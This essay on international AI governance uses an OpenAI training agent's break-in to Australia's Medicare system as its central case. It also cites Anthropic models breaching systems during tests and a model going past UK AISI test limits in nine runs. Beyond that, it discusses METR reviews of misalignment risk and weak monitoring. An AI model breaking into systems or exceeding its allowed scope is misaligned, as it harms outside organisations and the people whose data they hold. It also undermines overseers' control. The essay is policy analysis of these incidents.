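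Australia has not yet created a legal remedy. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that one was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The recommendations create no new duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

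The government did not publish the review's findings. If it also withholds them from other governments, those governments will have to learn the same lessons from their own incidents. A network could share such a review in confidence without any new powers.

### Whether outsiders can see the harm

Many privacy harms are visible. Anyone could see Grok's images on X, so journalists and campaigners could count them and show regulators whether the company's restrictions worked. By contrast, the clearest evidence of what the Medicare agent did was in OpenAI's own records, and OpenAI took weeks to find it.

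Developers can also miss incidents they are looking for. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. It missed a fourth, which it discovered in August while assembling records to share with METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI models. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An outside regulator would have needed the company's records to carry out that search.

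The best reply is that privacy regulators also investigated things they couldn't see, such as training data, and that outsiders do discover some safety incidents. OpenAI spoke publicly about what it called the "wiki incident" only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Government testers can find problems too. In nine of 43 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

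That discovery had a downside, because the British institute had deliberately connected its tests to the internet, a practice it has since stopped. Still, the discovery shows that a public body can observe dangerous behaviour directly if it has the model. It can't observe what happens in a company's own training runs, where the Medicare breach occurred.

### Whether a legal duty already exists

Privacy law gave Italy and Canada specific rules to enforce. It would have been little use to Australia, because OpenAI reported that the agent had taken no personal information. Even if it had, Australia's data breach rules would have required the agency that held the data to notify people, not the company whose software had broken in.

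Hacking is illegal in most countries, but the offence usually depends on the person's intent. About 80 countries, including Australia and the United States, have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires members to outlaw intentionally accessing a computer without permission. Under the convention, a company can be liable if poor supervision allowed someone acting under its authority to commit the offence for its benefit. An AI agent isn't a person, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted it to enter the portal. An Australian taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime. The government is also studying a "failure to prevent" offence, under which prosecutors might not need to prove that the company intended the break-in.

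Existing law can still help, however. The Budapest Convention already requires each member to keep a contact point open 24 hours a day for urgent help with investigations, which Australia could have used to ask American police to preserve evidence. In Europe, developers that signed the AI Act's code of practice have promised to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days of learning of it. OpenAI, which signed, took at least 29 days to tell Australia. If other countries adopted the European deadline, they would have a clear rule to enforce.

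A deadline would not have helped during the eight weeks when OpenAI itself didn't know. To cover that period, governments would also need to require monitoring of models during training and testing.

### Harm before release

Italy could address its concern about ChatGPT by stopping OpenAI from offering it to Italians. The Medicare agent, however, was not for sale anywhere. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the breach happened while it was training an internal-only model. Blocking ChatGPT in Australia would have punished OpenAI and its Australian users without restricting the model responsible.

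Some of the most capable models are available only to their developers' staff. When Anthropic assessed its own risks as of 15 July 2026, only its staff could use its most capable model overall. Developers use such models for their own research, sometimes for months before they release anything similar.

A government can still make market access depend on how a company handles its unreleased models. It could let OpenAI sell ChatGPT only if the company reports break-ins by any of its models, just as a food regulator may refuse imports from a factory it hasn't inspected. AI companies also need Australia's approval to build data centres there, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of those approvals.

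Such conditions would probably need new legislation. Privacy regulators could usually point to a breach of the law in the service they restricted, but a court might think it disproportionate to close a lawful service because of research in another country. The threat of closure is also weaker for a company that makes most of its money elsewhere, so several countries would have to act together.

### Whether a late remedy still helps

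The Canadian offices took three years to publish their findings on ChatGPT, but OpenAI could still correct a false statement about someone or mask names in its next training set. A ruling three years later can't reverse the damage if a model helps someone attack a power grid, or if thieves copy its weights (the numerical settings that make up a trained model).

People who favour learning from incidents can point to aviation. Investigators take a year or more to explain a crash, but their lessons prevent later crashes, and flying has become very safe. AI developers have mostly had small incidents so far, and each one gives them a chance to improve their monitoring before a larger one. The Medicare breach served as a warning and did fairly little harm, if OpenAI's account of what the agent took is correct.

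Learning from past failures works only if smaller failures come before serious ones of the same kind, and if developers and regulators fix the cause before models become much more capable. A very capable model could also cause harm in many places at once, whereas a plane crash destroys one aircraft. Late remedies are therefore useful for recurring faults like poor monitoring, but regulators must be able to intervene beforehand to prevent a catastrophe.

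### Expertise, access and METR's review of Anthropic

To intervene in time, a regulator must judge whether a model is dangerous before anything has gone wrong. METR's work with Anthropic shows that this is difficult even for specialists.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It thought its models were unlikely to be good at doing harmful things without anyone noticing. It also thought that severe, widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from less extreme cases.

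Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's training and safeguards, so their conclusion could stop holding as models improve. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

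The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator relying on the published report would have overrated one of the main safeguards.

Evidence that isn't public can also make a company look better. METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated AI research twice in 2026. The first time, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. The second time, METR had much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders therefore can't assume that the public documents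 are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

METR can't always share the evidence it sees. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. The concern is reasonable, since publishing a shortcut to more capable models could increase the risk. But the redactions leave a foreign regulator with METR's conclusion and few ways to check it.

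METR also worked on Anthropic's terms. The company could have vetoed the October review, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Four developers gave METR non-public information about their internal agents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so companies will sometimes share a lot voluntarily. They may share less if a reviewer's findings could delay a profitable model.

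Regulators don't need to employ all the experts. British financial regulators can require a bank to pay for an independent report by a "skilled person". The regulator can choose this person, who reports to it. A similar power over AI developers would let a body like METR do the technical work without a company veto. The regulator could share the findings in confidence with its foreign counterparts and publish a shorter version. The regulator would still need enough expertise to know what to ask and to recognise a poor answer.

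The privacy regulators' record only partly supports this reply. The Canadian offices could compel evidence, but OpenAI still denied them access to its systems. Access depends at least as much on a regulator's willingness to use its powers as on its technical skill.

### The developer's home government

Most leading Western developers are American, so a foreign regulator that wants records or staff testimony may need American help. The US government has sometimes used trade policy to resist foreign rules on its technology companies, and it may resist harder if those rules affect research it considers important to national security. The Straits Times reports that the Medicare breach has already increased scrutiny of Australia's technology relations with the United States.

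Host governments also have reasons to avoid confrontation. After OpenAI apologised, Albanese called the company constructive and said Australia saw AI as an opportunity. A country that wants OpenAI's investment may demand less of the company than one with nothing to gain from it.

Not all American officials want to protect American developers. State attorneys general are suing OpenAI, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" in September, where METR's president testified (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A model that breaks into Australian systems could just as easily break into American ones, so the two governments share an interest in fast reporting. They are less likely to agree on a rule that would delay an American model while a Chinese competitor continues.

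Some Chinese developers release models for anyone to download, and even the Chinese government can't recall copies that have been downloaded.

### Proposals for safety networks

Sharing incident reports is the least demanding proposal. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that countries can compare reports. The AI Incident Database, a public website, already has an entry for the Medicare breach, but it relies on public reports, so governments can't use it to learn about incidents that companies have kept private.

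AI developers might disclose more if they could report problems confidentially and with some protection from penalties. American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA in this way since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise those who promptly report an unintentional violation. A similar system for AI would require regulators to give up some chances to punish developers, which campaigners for stricter enforcement would dislike.

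Incident sharing would be a success if a government first learned through a network, rather than from the developer or the press, that a model had entered its systems, or if one company's report led another to find and fix the same fault. It would have failed if the reports contained only what newspapers had already published.

Common standards for testing models are a more ambitious aim. The testing institutes have begun to agree on methods, but they would also need to agree on which results should worry a developer. METR's pilot with four companies suggests that outsiders can ask competitors the same questions. The standards would be working if two institutes separately tested the same unreleased model, reached similar conclusions, and persuaded its developer to delay the release or add safeguards. Matching scores on public models would be much weaker evidence that the standards work.

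*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade restrictions to enforce such standards. An international organisation would certify whether each country regulates its AI developers adequately. Member countries would ban imports of goods that use AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them specialised inputs like AI chips. This would penalise governments for poor oversight, much as the Financial Action Task Force does, and would cover how developers train models as well as what they sell.

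The plan goes beyond an informal network because it needs a formal organisation and binding trade rules. A smaller group could start with one shared condition, such as a five-day deadline for reporting break-ins. If a developer changed how it handles internal models to keep access to the group's markets, that would be evidence for this approach. If developers withdrew from the smaller markets, or an American tariff threat led members to drop the condition, that would suggest market access is too weak for this purpose.

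### The case for licensing or a treaty

Supporters of licensing think regulators should not have to wait for an incident or rely on a company's goodwill. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly by requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model or even to develop one. To get a licence, a developer would have to show that its model was safe enough, whereas privacy regulators usually have to prove that a company broke the law. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that licensing could entrench large companies and that those companies might gain too much influence over the regulator.

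*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an essay in a campaign newsletter, calls for an independent American regulator that could inspect developers and see their confidential information. It argues that the United States created such a body for nuclear power without waiting for a meltdown. But until 1975, the agency that regulated American reactors was also responsible for promoting them, and fuel had partly melted at a commercial reactor near Detroit in 1966. The nuclear analogy still supports the narrower point that a regulator should be separate from the officials who want the industry to grow.

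Licensing would solve several problems in the Medicare case. Before training began, an inspector could ask whether the agent could reach the internet and who would notice if it misbehaved. But the inspector would face the same technical uncertainty as METR and might approve a dangerous model, much as British supervisors approved Northern Rock's risk estimates shortly before the run on the bank.

The case for licensing would be stronger if developers kept having similar break-ins after promising better monitoring, or if inspectors with compulsory access found serious problems that voluntary reviewers had missed. It would be weaker if a licensing authority spent months on applications and found nothing that the developers' own tests had missed.

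A licence works only in the country that issues it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, therefore wants a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the institute, proposes limits on the size of training runs. Governments would track AI chips and monitor how their owners use them, so that each country could check the others' compliance. The United States and China would have to lead, since a treaty without either one would leave some of the most capable developers free to continue.

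A treaty could in principle bind national champions, while Verdier expects informal networks to avoid binding them. It would probably take years to negotiate, and neither government has agreed to comparable limits. The case for a treaty would be much stronger if a country refused to restrain a dangerous developer because it feared falling behind. A treaty would add less if the main governments separately adopted similar rules and enforced them on their own companies.

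Australia's planned legislation could provide some early evidence. Lawmakers could set a deadline for reporting incidents, extend it to models that a developer uses only internally, and let the new regulator send someone to inspect the records. If OpenAI then reported incidents to other governments just as quickly, one country's rule would have done what a network of regulators is meant to achieve. If it reported that quickly only to Australia, other governments would have a reason to adopt the same rule together.
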